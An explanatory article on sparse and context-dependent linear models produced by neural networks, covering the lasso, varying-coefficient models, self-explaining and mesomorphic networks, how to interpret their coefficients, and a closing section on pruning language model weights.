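# Neural networks that output sparse linear models

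## Linear models, the lasso and coefficients that change with context

A neural network usually takes in a description of a case and returns a prediction, such as a price or a diagnosis. Some networks return a small linear model instead. For example, a network might take the location of a flat and output a coefficient for each of the flat's attributes. The predicted price is then the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by its coefficient. Most of the coefficients are exactly zero, so a reader can see which attributes affected the price and how much each one contributed. Researchers build these networks to combine the readability of linear models, which are often too rigid to predict well, with the accuracy of ordinary neural networks, which are very hard to read. The idea draws on two older lines of work in statistics, one on setting coefficients to zero and the other on letting them vary.

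### Reading a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a number and adds up the products. With explanatory features x₁, …, xₚ, the prediction is

ŷ = β₀ + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₚβₚ.

The numbers β₁, …, βₚ are the coefficients, and β₀, the intercept, is the prediction when every feature is zero. Suppose a model prices flats, in thousands of euros, from the floor area in square metres, the number of bathrooms, and an elevator indicator that is 1 if the building has an elevator and 0 if not:

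price = 40 + 3 × area + 12 × bathrooms + 20 × elevator.

The model's price for an 80-square-metre flat with one bathroom and an elevator is 40 + 240 + 12 + 20 = 312, or €312,000. The coefficient 20 means that if two flats have the same area and number of bathrooms but only one has an elevator, the model's price for that one is €20,000 higher.

The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's unit. If the area is in square feet, the 3 becomes about 0.28 and the predictions stay the same. Statisticians therefore usually rescale features to a common spread before they compare or penalise coefficients. A coefficient also doesn't establish a cause. The 2015 textbook *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Martin Wainwright, fits the crime rates of 50 US cities to five features and reports a coefficient of 10.98 for police funding per resident. More funding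 is associated with more reported crime, probably because police resources go where crime is high.

### The lasso

The standard way to choose coefficients is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors on past data. It almost never sets a coefficient to zero, so with several hundred features the list is too long to read. The estimates can also vary so much from sample to sample that predictions become less accurate. The two usual remedies were subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection keeps or drops whole features, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different model. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, is more stable but keeps every feature. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) proposed the lasso, which shrinks coefficients as ridge regression does and also sets some of them to zero.

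The lasso works through the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

‖β‖₁ = |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|.

The norm ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so it equals 5 for (3, −2, 0). The lasso minimises the squared error subject to ‖β‖₁ ≤ t, and a smaller budget t gives more zero coefficients. An equivalent form drops the constraint and adds λ‖β‖₁ to the error, where a larger penalty strength λ gives more zeros. For every budget small enough to change the solution, some penalty strength gives the same solution. Papers use λ for either quantity, so a larger λ can mean more zeros or fewer, depending on the paper.

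An example from Tibshirani's paper, in which the true relation is y = 6x₁ + 3x₂, helps explain why the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero. If the two features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the error of a pair of coefficients is proportional to (6 − β₁)² + (3 − β₂)². Suppose the L1 penalty limits |β₁| + |β₂| to 2. The pair (2, 0) gives an error of 16 + 9 = 25, while (1.9, 0.1) gives 16.81 + 8.41 = 25.22. Shifting more weight to the second coefficient increases the error further, so the best solution sets that coefficient to exactly zero.

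If we replace the L1 constraint with a squared one, β₁² + β₂² ≤ 4, the pair (2, 0) is still allowed and its error is still 25. But 0.1 squared is only 0.01, so raising the second coefficient to 0.1 lowers the first only to 1.9975, and the error drops to 24.43. The best pair is about (1.79, 0.89). Moving a coefficient slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to a squared penalty, so nearly every coefficient ends up nonzero. The L1 penalty grows by the same amount for every step of a given size, including the first, so a weak feature's coefficient stays at zero when the reduction in error is too small to offset the penalty.

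In this uncorrelated setting both methods have a simple formula. Ridge regression divides every least-squares value by a common factor, here about 3.35, and a nonzero number stays nonzero after division. The lasso subtracts a common amount θ from every absolute value and stops at zero:

βⱼ = sign(bⱼ) · max(|bⱼ| − θ, 0),

where bⱼ is the least-squares value. With θ = 4, the 6 becomes 2 and the 3 becomes 0. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding, and some coefficient networks apply the same operation to their outputs.

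On the crime data, with a budget chosen by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data, measuring the error on the rest, and rotating the parts), the lasso drops both features about college attendance and degrees. It also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. The coefficient on police funding falls from 10.98 to 8.84, but a least-squares refit on the three remaining features raises it to 11.29. Lasso coefficients therefore tend to be too small, even when the lasso selects the right features. The number of features kept also depends partly on the convention for choosing the budget. The budget with the lowest cross-validated error keeps three features, while a common, more cautious rule, which takes the smallest budget whose error is within one standard error of that minimum, keeps one.

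Dropping features doesn't always make predictions worse. In another of the textbook's examples, a lasso classifier uses the activity of 4,718 genes to sort 349 patients into 15 cancer types. It gives a nonzero weight to only 254 of the genes and misclassifies about 10% of cases, compared with 13% for a standard classifier that uses all the genes.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, advise against interpreting a sparse set of coefficients that changes when the data change slightly. In the extreme case where a dataset contains the same column twice, the lasso can split one coefficient between the two copies in any proportion, with the same fit and the same L1 norm. A zero coefficient on one copy therefore isn't evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

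### Letting the coefficients vary

The pricing formula above assigns one elevator premium and one price per square metre to an entire city, but *BooST* (2018) found in Melbourne sales data that an extra square foot is worth more the closer a house is to the centre. *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models* (Fan and Zhang, 2008) gives two examples from other fields. The usual model of infant mortality in China assumes that each factor has the same influence in every year, although the country has changed dramatically since 1949. Standard growth equations likewise apply one set of coefficients to countries at every stage of development. Fan and Zhang keep the form of these equations but let the coefficients vary.

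William Cleveland, Eric Grosse and William Shyu introduced the varying-coefficient model in 1991, and Hastie and Tibshirani extended it in 1993. It adds a second group of inputs, the contextual features z, such as location, time or age, and makes each coefficient a function βⱼ(z) of them. The model is still linear within any one context, so each coefficient can be interpreted as before, but only for that context, such as how much an elevator adds to the prediction at a given location. In *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models* (1999), Fan and Zhang applied the model to two years of daily hospital admissions in Hong Kong to see how the association between three air pollutants and circulatory and respiratory illness changed over time.

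One way to estimate such functions is to fit a separate linear model around each context, giving more weight to cases with similar contexts. Hastie and Tibshirani instead fitted all the functions together and added a penalty on each coefficient's curvature, λⱼ ∫ βⱼ″(z)² dz. This penalty favours coefficients that change smoothly with context, but it does not push them to zero.

Letting coefficients vary with context can improve predictions even on a small dataset. *Varying Coefficient Model via Adaptive Spline Fitting* (2022) used the Boston housing data, which covers 506 census districts, with the share of "lower-status" residents as context. Its cross-validated squared error was 20.51, against 23.52 for a plain linear model that used the same features plus the context variable. The coefficient on the number of rooms was mostly positive but shrank towards insignificance as that share rose.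 Readers still have to decide when such a coefficient is small enough to ignore, which they would not have to do if it were exactly zero.

*A Pliable Lasso* (Tibshirani and Friedman, 2017) lets coefficients vary with the context but selects one set of features for all contexts. Each coefficient is a constant plus a linear function of the context, βⱼ + z·θⱼ, and a lasso-type penalty acts on both parts. The varying part may be nonzero only if the constant part is, so a feature that the penalty removes is absent in every context. The coefficient of a feature that stays is zero in a given context only by coincidence. In a simulation with 100 cases and 20 features, the method correctly found the two features whose effects depended on the context, but it also gave small coefficients to some features that had no effect.

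The remaining step is to let the selection itself depend on the context. Leaving out the intercept, the progression is

fixed coefficients: ŷ = Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ

varying coefficients: ŷ = Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(z)

sparse varying coefficients: ŷ = Σ xⱼβⱼ(z), summed only over j in S(z).

The sparsity pattern S(z) is the set of features whose coefficients are nonzero in context z. In the pricing example, S(z) might contain area and bathrooms in the old town, and area, bathrooms and elevator in a district of tower blocks. The ordinary lasso is the special case where neither β nor S depends on z, and the classical varying-coefficient model is the case where S(z) always contains every feature.

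*Local Adaptive Grouped Regularization and its Oracle Properties for Varying Coefficient Regression* (2014) fitted a model of this last kind to Boston home prices, with coefficients that varied by census tract and could be exactly zero. The property-tax coefficient was negative in most tracts and exactly zero in 50 of the 506, and the paper maps where each feature is active. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023) therefore overstated slightly when they called the model "seemingly previously unstudied" in *The Contextual Lasso*, but they did add a neural network that learns the whole function from context to sparse coefficients.

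### Networks that produce the coefficients

A neural network here is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many passes through the data, in the direction that reduces the error. Such a function can fit very irregular patterns, which is useful here because nobody knows in advance how the elevator premium varies across a city.

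A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another model. When the other model is linear, the hypernetwork is a coefficient network, which maps context to coefficients. Training requires no examples of correct coefficients. For each past sale, the network converts the location into coefficients, the linear model combines them with the flat's features to give a price, and the error in that price determines how the network's weights change. The raw outputs, the dense coefficients η(z), are practically never exactly zero, so a further operation has to turn them into a sparse β(z). Only the output coefficients need to be sparse; the network itself may have thousands of weights, all nonzero. Pruning, which deletes weights, serves a different purpose.

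Murdoch and colleagues distinguish between models whose form makes them readable and post hoc methods, which extract an explanation from a model after training. LIME, a post hoc method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, varies the inputs around one case, records the trained model's prediction for each variant, and fits a small linear model to those predictions. SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), divides a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one changes the prediction when added to different sets of the others.

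LIME's result can look just like the output of a coefficient network, with a number for each feature of one case. But LIME's linear model approximates a prediction that another model computed, and the approximation may be poor. In a coefficient network, the linear model computes the prediction itself, so the coefficients show exactly how the features were combined to give the price. They don't show why the network assigned those coefficients to that location. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list doubtful faithfulness and heavy computation among the weaknesses of post hoc methods. They also warn that built-in coefficients can be unstable or reflect spurious correlations unless the design constrains them.

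### The elevator coefficient in Beijing

Thompson and colleagues illustrate varying sparsity with property sales in Beijing. The contextual features are longitude and latitude. The explanatory features are the floor, the numbers of living rooms and bathrooms, the renovation condition, and whether there is an elevator. For any point on the map, the network outputs five coefficients and an intercept, which are used to calculate a price per square metre from the explanatory features. On average, 2.9 of the five coefficients are nonzero.

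The elevator coefficient is zero throughout the inner city and positive further out. The floor coefficient is negative in the centre, where a higher floor lowers the price, and mostly zero beyond it, so sellers in the two areas would see models with different features. Thompson and colleagues explain both patterns by the age of the buildings. Older blocks in the centre typically have no elevator, so upper floors mean stairs. Renovation adds value everywhere, and most in the old centre. In an earlier fit to Beijing prices, from *Tree Boosted Varying Coefficient Models* (2019), elevators also added more value on the outskirts, but there a higher floor also raised the price.

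Buyers in the centre might still pay more for an elevator, even though its coefficient there is zero. Where hardly any buildings have one, the sales contain little information about how much it would add to the price, and a penalty on the size of coefficients then pushes the elevator coefficient to zero. Thompson and colleagues also barred the elevator and renovation coefficients from going negative, because neither attribute should lower a price. That rule by itself sets the elevator coefficient to zero wherever the network's raw value is negative, and on the map these zeros look the same as those from coefficients that were merely small.

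## What a coefficient means when it depends on the input

In the Beijing model, location alone determines the coefficients, and the model then multiplies them by the flat's attributes. Many other networks use every feature for both jobs. The contextual features z and the explanatory features x are then the same, and the prediction is

ŷ = β₀(x) + x₁β₁(x) + … + xₚβₚ(x).

The output for any single case is still an exact sum, but the coefficients lose their usual meaning. In the pricing formula, an elevator always added €20,000. If the elevator is also an input to the coefficient network, adding one can change every coefficient, so the price may rise by a different amount or fall.

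### Networks that use every feature twice

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced a well-known design of this kind in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). They started from linear regression and let a neural network choose the coefficients separately for each input. They warned that without further constraints, the resulting model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network.

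The warning is justified, because the linear form rules out almost nothing. Take any smooth function f that is zero when all features are zero, and let ∇f, the gradient, be the list of its slopes, one for each feature. If we average those slopes along the straight line from zero to x and use the averages as coefficients,

β(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(tx) dt,

then β(x)·x equals f(x) exactly, since average slope times distance gives the total change. Every such function is therefore a "linear model with varying coefficients", however complicated it is. With a free intercept the trick is even simpler: set β₀(x) = f(x) and every other coefficient to zero.

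Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remedy was to require the coefficients to be stable. Near any input x₀, the coefficients may change by at most a constant times the change in the features, so the model behaves almost like one fixed linear model there. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that people often assume an explanation for one case also holds for similar cases, and may make a wrong decision if it doesn't.

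Stability is hard to enforce directly, so self-explaining networks add a penalty to the prediction error during training:

λ ‖∇f(x) − β(x)‖.

If the coefficients were constant, the slopes of f would equal them and the penalty would be zero. A larger λ gives steadier coefficients. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also saw a trade-off on tabular data, although the penalty often improved accuracy at first. For images, where single pixels mean little, the network can multiply its coefficients by learned concepts, such as a diagonal pen stroke. The penalty then compares slopes with respect to those concepts.

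Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) left the penalty out of *DeepCoDA*. They worked mainly with data on gut bacteria, which laboratories measure as shares of a total, so when one share rises the others have to fall. Their network forms logarithms of ratios between groups of bacteria and gives each patient a separate set of coefficients on those ratios. Half of their 25 datasets had about 220 samples or fewer, and to keep the coefficients from varying too much, they produced them with a small network that had one hidden layer of 16 units. This limits how complicated the coefficients' dependence on the input can be, but it doesn't tie them to the slopes of the prediction.

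*LocalGLMnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2021) applies the idea to generalised linear models, which pass the weighted sum through a fixed function to predict, for example, a probability or an expected count. A feature whose coefficient is the same for every input has an ordinary linear effect, and the analyst can drop a feature whose coefficient is close to zero everywhere. Each coefficient can depend on all the features, so the model can represent interactions, unlike additive networks, which give each feature its own small network and add up the results.

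In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) trained a deep hypernetwork that outputs an intercept and a coefficient for every feature for each input, with a separate set for each class in classification. They added an L1 penalty on those outputs, which may still leave small values instead of exact zeros, but no stability penalty. They measure a feature's importance by its contribution xⱼβⱼ(x), which is how much the linear model's output would change if the feature became zero and the coefficients stayed the same. In the actual network, the coefficients would usually change too.

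Kadra and colleagues expected a shared network to learn similar coefficients for similar cases without being explicitly trained to. On a toy problem with two classes shaped like half-moons, they used each point's linear model to classify its neighbours. The models were right for 84% of the 10 nearest neighbours and 77% of the 200 nearest. Guessing would get 50%, since they took equal numbers from each class. The linear models were therefore useful for nearby points as well as their own, at least in a problem with two features.

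*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) calls such designs "pseudo-linear models" and classifies them as readable by design if a person can interpret the features. But interpretable features are not enough to make a model readable if several sets of coefficients would give the same prediction.

### One prediction, many sets of coefficients

Consider the function f(x) = x₁x₂. We can write it in linear form with the coefficients (x₂, 0), since x₂ times x₁ is the product. The coefficients (0, x₁) work equally well, and so does any weighted average of the two, (w·x₂, (1 − w)·x₁). All of them give the right prediction for every input. At x = (4, 1), where the prediction is 4, some of the options are:

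| Rule for the coefficients | Coefficients at (4, 1) | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first feature, (x₂, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| All on the second feature, (0, x₁) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Equal average, (x₂/2, x₁/2) | (0.5, 2) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Slopes of f, (x₂, x₁) | (1, 4) | 8 | 5 |

Prediction accuracy cannot be used to choose among the first three rows, because each input gives only one equation, β(x)·x = f(x), for p unknown coefficients, where p is the number of features. SHAP and integrated gradients, a post hoc method that averages slopes along a line as in the formula above, divide up a prediction by fixed rules. With a baseline of zero, both would split this product equally. Richman and Wüthrich describe LocalGLMnet's decomposition as in the spirit of these methods, but its linear form contains no such rule, so the division depends on what training happens to find.

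An L1 penalty does select a single set of coefficients, but a misleading one. At (4, 1), a coefficient of 1 on x₁ adds 4 to the prediction, while a coefficient of 1 on x₂ adds only 1, so the coefficients with the smallest L1 norm that give a prediction of 4 are (1, 0). At (1, 4), by the same reasoning, they are (0, 1). The sparsity pattern flips even though the function treats the two features alike and both matter at both points. At (4, 1) the coefficient on x₂ is zero, yet lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 would take the prediction from 4 to 0. The slope there is 4 with respect to x₂ and only 1 with respect to x₁, so the penalty has removed the feature to which the prediction is more sensitive.

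The problem also occurs when the true relation is linear. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give the example y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x = (2, 4), a network can produce the correct answer, 14, with the coefficients (7, 0) instead of (1, 3). They argue that the L1 penalty encourages this kind of collapse. That is true in general but not of this pair, whose L1 norm is 7, compared with 4 for the true coefficients. The pair with the smallest L1 norm that gives 14 is (0, 3.5). The penalty favours whichever feature has the largest value in the case at hand, regardless of its true effect. At (4, 2), where the answer is 10, it would therefore favour the 
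coefficients (2.5, 0), which use only x₁, the weaker feature.

Mesomorphic networks also penalise the intercept, at the same rate as the other coefficients. The intercept acts like the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1. After standardisation, which gives each feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, many cases have no feature larger than 1 in absolute value. For those cases, the solution with the smallest penalty puts the entire prediction into the intercept.

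This happened in an experiment by Hammer and colleagues, who trained a mesomorphic network on 2,000 cases of y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. At one arbitrarily chosen test case, x = (−0.095, −0.333), the true slopes are 0.667 and 0.905, and the noise-free value of y is 0.604. The network gave an intercept of 0.593 and coefficients of −0.005 and 0.009, so a reader would conclude that neither feature matters. Its squared error on the test data was 0.0115, close to the minimum of about 0.01 that the noise allows. With a more elaborate coefficient network and the same penalty, the coefficients were 0.488 and 0.702, much closer to the true slopes, although the test error was four times as large. The collapse therefore also depends on the architecture and on how training goes, and one case isn't enough to judge how common it is.

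Requiring stable coefficients doesn't determine a single set of them. In the product example, both (x₂, 0) and (0, x₁) change smoothly and no faster than the features do, so both satisfy the stability condition. Ji and colleagues list other constraints researchers have placed on such coefficients, including non-negative weights that add up to one, a cap on the L1 norm, and a fixed number of selected features. Some of these narrow the choice, but a constraint can leave only one set of coefficients without making that set meaningful, as with the L1 penalty.

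### Coefficients and slopes

The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when one feature changes slightly. This makes it a natural candidate for the coefficients, but a linear model that uses it can give the wrong prediction. In the last row of the table, using the slopes of x₁x₂ as coefficients gives 8 instead of 4.

This is an instance of a general restriction. Suppose that f(x) = β(x)·x, with no intercept, and that β(x) is the gradient of f. Then f(x) = ∇f(x)·x at every point. Now fix x, multiply all the features by a number t > 0, and follow the prediction φ(t) = f(tx). By the chain rule,

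φ′(t) = ∇f(tx)·x = (1/t) ∇f(tx)·(tx) = φ(t)/t.

The derivative of φ(t)/t is φ′(t)/t − φ(t)/t², which is then zero, so φ(t)/t is constant and

f(tx) = t·f(x).

By Euler's theorem, a function satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x exactly when it is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling every feature must double the prediction. Some nonlinear functions qualify, such as the larger of x₁ and x₂, whose coefficients are (1, 0) or (0, 1) depending on which feature is larger. But if f is also differentiable at zero, it must be an ordinary linear function with fixed coefficients.

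The stability penalty of self-explaining networks asks for this equality between coefficients and slopes. If the model has no intercept, the penalty can reach zero only for homogeneous functions, and for other functions it works against the prediction error. We can calculate the smallest possible gap. Since (∇f(x) − β(x))·x = ∇f(x)·x − f(x), the distance between slopes and coefficients is at least

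|∇f(x)·x − f(x)| / ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector.

*CoxSE* (2024), by Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, uses this penalty in a model without an intercept. The model extends the Cox model, a standard method in medicine for predicting the time until an event such as death, by replacing the linear risk score with β(x)·x. One of the test datasets has the true score 3x₀² + 2x₁² + x₂². The obvious coefficients are (3x₀, 2x₁, x₂), but the slopes are twice as large, (6x₀, 4x₁, 2x₂). At x = (1, 1, 1) the score is 6, and any coefficients that give this score are at a Euclidean distance of at least about 3.5 from the slopes.

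CoxSE still put 75.29% of comparable pairs of simulated patients in the right order, almost the same as the 75.30% for a network without the linear form. This doesn't show whether the penalty distorted the score, because the square root of the true score is homogeneous of degree one and ranks patients in the same order as the true score.

A free intercept removes the restriction. For any smooth f we can use the slopes as coefficients and set

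β₀(x) = f(x) − ∇f(x)·x.

This is the tangent to f at x. For the product at (4, 1), the coefficients are (1, 4) and the intercept is −4, which gives −4 + 4 + 4 = 4. Both features now have nonzero coefficients that correctly describe small changes. But the two contributions of 4 add up to twice the prediction, and an intercept that varies with the input subtracts the excess. In an ordinary linear model, a coefficient gives both the effect of a change and the feature's share of the prediction relative to a fixed starting point. When the coefficients depend on the same features they multiply, those two quantities can differ, and the designer has to decide which one the coefficient should represent.

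Hammer and colleagues wanted a coefficient to mean the effect of a change in its input. They create artificial cases between a training case and randomly chosen others with a similar outcome. For each artificial case, they compare the full network's prediction with the prediction from the original case's linear model, and penalise the squared difference. They chose this over matching the gradient because the slopes of a deep network can be noisy at very small scales, and penalising them requires a second derivative, which takes a lot of computation. In the experiment above, the penalty changed the coefficients from nearly zero to 0.656 and 0.913, against true slopes of 0.667 and 0.905, with almost no change in test error. But it doesn't guarantee correct coefficients. With the more elaborate network, the coefficient on x₁ was still too small, at 0.567.

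Another way to get a definite answer is to fit the coefficients to many cases at once. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) start with a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table from labelled example rows. They fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, they find the training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly, fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows, and add the two sets of coefficients.

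Both fits use the elastic net, which combines the lasso penalty with a squared one. The squared penalty ensures a unique solution for a given set of neighbours. The coefficients still depend on which rows count as neighbours, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the feature contributions don't show how the features influenced the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients. Adding two sparse models also makes exact zeros rarer, because a feature drops out only if both models leave it out or their coefficients cancel.

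### Limiting what a coefficient can depend on

The ambiguity in x₁x₂ arises because either feature can appear in the other's coefficient. One way to avoid this is to let each coefficient depend only on its own feature, which makes the prediction a sum of terms xⱼβⱼ(xⱼ). If the features vary independently, each term is unique. Alabdallah and colleagues tested a version of CoxSE with this restriction. It matched the full model on the quadratic score, but when they added the interaction 3x₀x₁, it ordered 70.93% of pairs correctly, compared with 77.93% for the full model. Even with the restriction, a coefficient can still differ from the slope, as in the term 3x₀², where the coefficient is 3x₀ and the slope is 6x₀.

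NIMO does the opposite and lets each coefficient depend on every feature except its own. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, write the prediction as

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼ βⱼ (1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0.

Here βⱼ is a fixed number for the whole dataset, x₋ⱼ means all the features except xⱼ, and gⱼ is a correction computed by a neural network shared across all features. The network receives the features with xⱼ set to zero and a code that identifies j. The model subtracts the network's output for all-zero features, so the correction is zero when all the features are zero. Since the features are standardised, this is the average case. There, at least, βⱼ is exactly the slope of the prediction with respect to xⱼ.

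Elsewhere the slope has more parts:

∂f/∂xⱼ = βⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)) + Σ_{i≠j} xᵢ βᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ.

The sum on the right appears because xⱼ also affects the other features' corrections. Xu and colleagues add a lasso penalty that can set βⱼ to zero, but this removes only xⱼ's own term, and xⱼ may still influence the prediction through those corrections.

NIMO has unique fixed coefficients but not unique corrections. In the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, both fixed coefficients are 1, and the product x₁x₂ can be included in the correction to either one. The coefficients for an individual case are then (1 + x₂, 1) or (1, 1 + x₁). The slopes are (1 + x₂, 1 + x₁) either way, so they are safer to report.

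The clear reading at the average case also limits what NIMO can represent. If all features but one are zero, its prediction is a straight line in the remaining one, so it can't represent a curve like x₁², such as a risk that is high for both the young and the old. It can't represent the plain product x₁x₂ exactly either. The product is zero whenever either feature is zero, which forces both fixed coefficients to zero and makes the whole prediction zero. The model can only approximate the product, with tiny fixed coefficients and huge corrections.

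### Separating the context from the explanatory features

The split in the Beijing model avoids these problems. In the form

f(z, x) = β₀(z) + Σⱼ xⱼ βⱼ(z),

a change in xⱼ leaves the coefficients alone. With z held constant, βⱼ(z) is exactly the slope of the prediction with respect to xⱼ, and the contribution of xⱼ grows in proportion to xⱼ. The two readings coincide again, as in an ordinary linear model, and Euler's theorem imposes no restriction because the slopes no longer involve z.

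The coefficients are also unique if x varies enough within each context. Suppose two sets of coefficients give the same predictions in context z, and call their differences δ₀, δ₁, …, δₚ. Then

δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ = 0

for every x that occurs in that context. If the values of x there don't all satisfy a single equation of this kind, every difference must be zero, and the two sets are the same. This takes at least p + 1 different cases per context. When x and z are the same, each context contains exactly one x, so the condition fails completely.

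The condition can also fail in milder ways. Where no building has an elevator, any elevator coefficient fits equally well. Or every flat in some district might have exactly one bathroom per 40 square metres. The earlier pricing formula has coefficients of 3 per square metre and 12 per bathroom, but 3.3 per square metre and zero per bathroom would give the same prices there, as would 132 per bathroom and zero per square metre. As with a duplicated column, a zero coefficient on either feature then doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant.

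When the context z is continuous, as with coordinates, few sales share the same z. The network has to pool information from nearby contexts, which works only if the coefficients change little between neighboring cases. A network flexible enough to give each sale its own coefficients would again have only one equation for each set of coefficients.

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, took this risk into account. One of their tasks was to classify households as poor or not poor. The context is a satellite image of the area, the explanatory features are answers to a survey, and the network turns the image into a linear model of the answers, since the signs of poverty may differ between cities and the countryside. To keep the network from inventing an unstable model for every image, they gave it a dictionary of K sparse linear models θ₁, …, θ_K, which it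 learns during training and shares across all contexts. For each image the network outputs only weights, and the coefficients are the weighted average

β(z) = α₁(z)θ₁ + … + α_K(z)θ_K,

where the weights αₖ(z) are non-negative and add up to one. A reader can inspect the K models to see the main patterns in the whole dataset.

A weighted average of sparse models is usually less sparse than the models themselves. If one model uses only the first feature and another uses only the second, any mixture of them uses both. If the weights come from a softmax, which never outputs an exact zero, then every context uses all the features that appear anywhere in the dictionary, apart from chance cancellations. Contexts then differ only in the values of their coefficients, not in which features they use.

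*Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas, 2026) goes further and assumes that only a few contexts exist, each with its own fixed linear model. Its example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. Standard devices use one formula for everyone and are less accurate on darker skin, so skin shade is a natural context.

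In the simplest version of Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas's network, cut points on a single contextual feature separate the contexts. Each time the feature passes a cut point, a pair of units switches on and adds the difference between the new context's linear model and the previous one. In the third context, the output is f₁ + (f₂ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂) = f₃. They prove that suitable weights always exist, though training may find other weights that are harder to interpret. In 50 simulations with three contexts, the network had a lower average error than an ordinary network with the same number of weights (37), and a similar median error. An ordinary network with 67 weights was the most accurate, so the benefit of the structure was a smaller model.

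Separating the inputs also limits what the model can represent. Within a context, the prediction must be linear in x, so the model can't represent the product x₁x₂ of two explanatory features unless the analyst adds it as a feature. If x₂ is the context, the only possible coefficient on x₁ is x₂, and if x₁ is the context, the only possible coefficient on x₂ is x₁. Each reading is unique, but it depends on which feature the analyst chose as the context, and that feature's effect no longer appears among the coefficients. A reader can recover the effect from a map when the context is two coordinates, but there is no comparable way to display it when the context is a satellite image.

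The split can also fail when the context alone predicts the answer. Al-Shedivat and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the context perfectly separates two classes. Their network learned two linear models and used each for only one class, so the choice of model revealed the class and the explanatory features contributed nothing useful to the prediction. This is more likely when the explanatory features come from the context itself, for example when z is a text and x consists of word counts from the same text. Each z then determines its x, so x lacks the variation at a fixed z that would make the coefficients unique.

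Their countermeasure tests whether the explanatory features matter. It applies the coefficients for one case to the features of other cases in the same training batch and averages the predicted probabilities. If the average is still close to 0 or 1, the coefficients alone determine the answer, and the training objective penalises this. With this penalty, the network learned models that separated the classes within each context on the artificial data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the explanatory features contribute to accuracy, but with only two classes the bound is never positive, so it guarantees nothing.

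The analyst usually decides on the split before training, using knowledge of the subject. Thompson and colleagues assume that the inputs already fall into two groups, and Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas take the contextual features as known. In contextual explanation networks, the context is often raw data such as an image or a text, while domain experts pick the explanatory features from variables they understand. Al-Shedivat and colleagues caution that this selection is often arbitrary and can strongly affect the explanations. If the chosen features are weak predictors of the outcome within a context, the network may learn to ignore them.

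A reasonable starting point is to make a feature explanatory if readers want to know its effect, and contextual if they would hold it constant when comparing cases. A buyer comparing flats in one neighbourhood wants to know how much an elevator adds to the price, so the elevator is explanatory and the location is contextual. Some features, such as floor area, seem to belong in both groups if they affect the price and also change how much an elevator adds. Using area in both lets the model represent that interaction, but area is then constant within each context, so the data cannot separate its coefficient from the intercept.

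## Sparse outputs and sparse weights

Once the analyst has chosen the explanatory features, the coefficient network has to leave most of them out of each case's linear model. Most research on sparse neural networks instead sets weights in the network itself to zero, usually to make the network smaller and faster. Both lines of work use the L1 norm and much of the same vocabulary, but either kind of sparsity can occur without the other.

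### Pruning weights

Pruning sets a neural network's less important weights to zero. Much current work prunes large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer must read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so having fewer weights to read can speed up generation.

The gain is smaller than the share of weights removed, because the computer also has to keep track of where the remaining weights are. *SparseDecoding* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) removed half the weights from the prunable layers of four language models with 8 to 70 billion weights. With NVIDIA's standard software for sparse matrices, the smallest model ran at 0.85 to 0.87 times its unpruned speed. With the paper's own routine, which marks each position with a single bit, the four models ran 1.34 to 1.48 times as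 fast as their unpruned versions.

This routine needs a regular pattern, such as two nonzero weights in every group of four, and imposing the pattern lowers quality. On a writing benchmark with scores from 1 to 10, the model Qwen3-32B fell from 6.48 to 5.31 with the two-in-four pattern, but only to 6.09 when the pruning method could remove any half of the weights. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) limits the damage by leaving part of each weight matrix unpruned. Removing a quarter of the weights in the pruned layers lowered the same model's average over four other benchmarks only from 71.68 to 70.76. SpenseGPT speeds up generation by at most 1.2 times.

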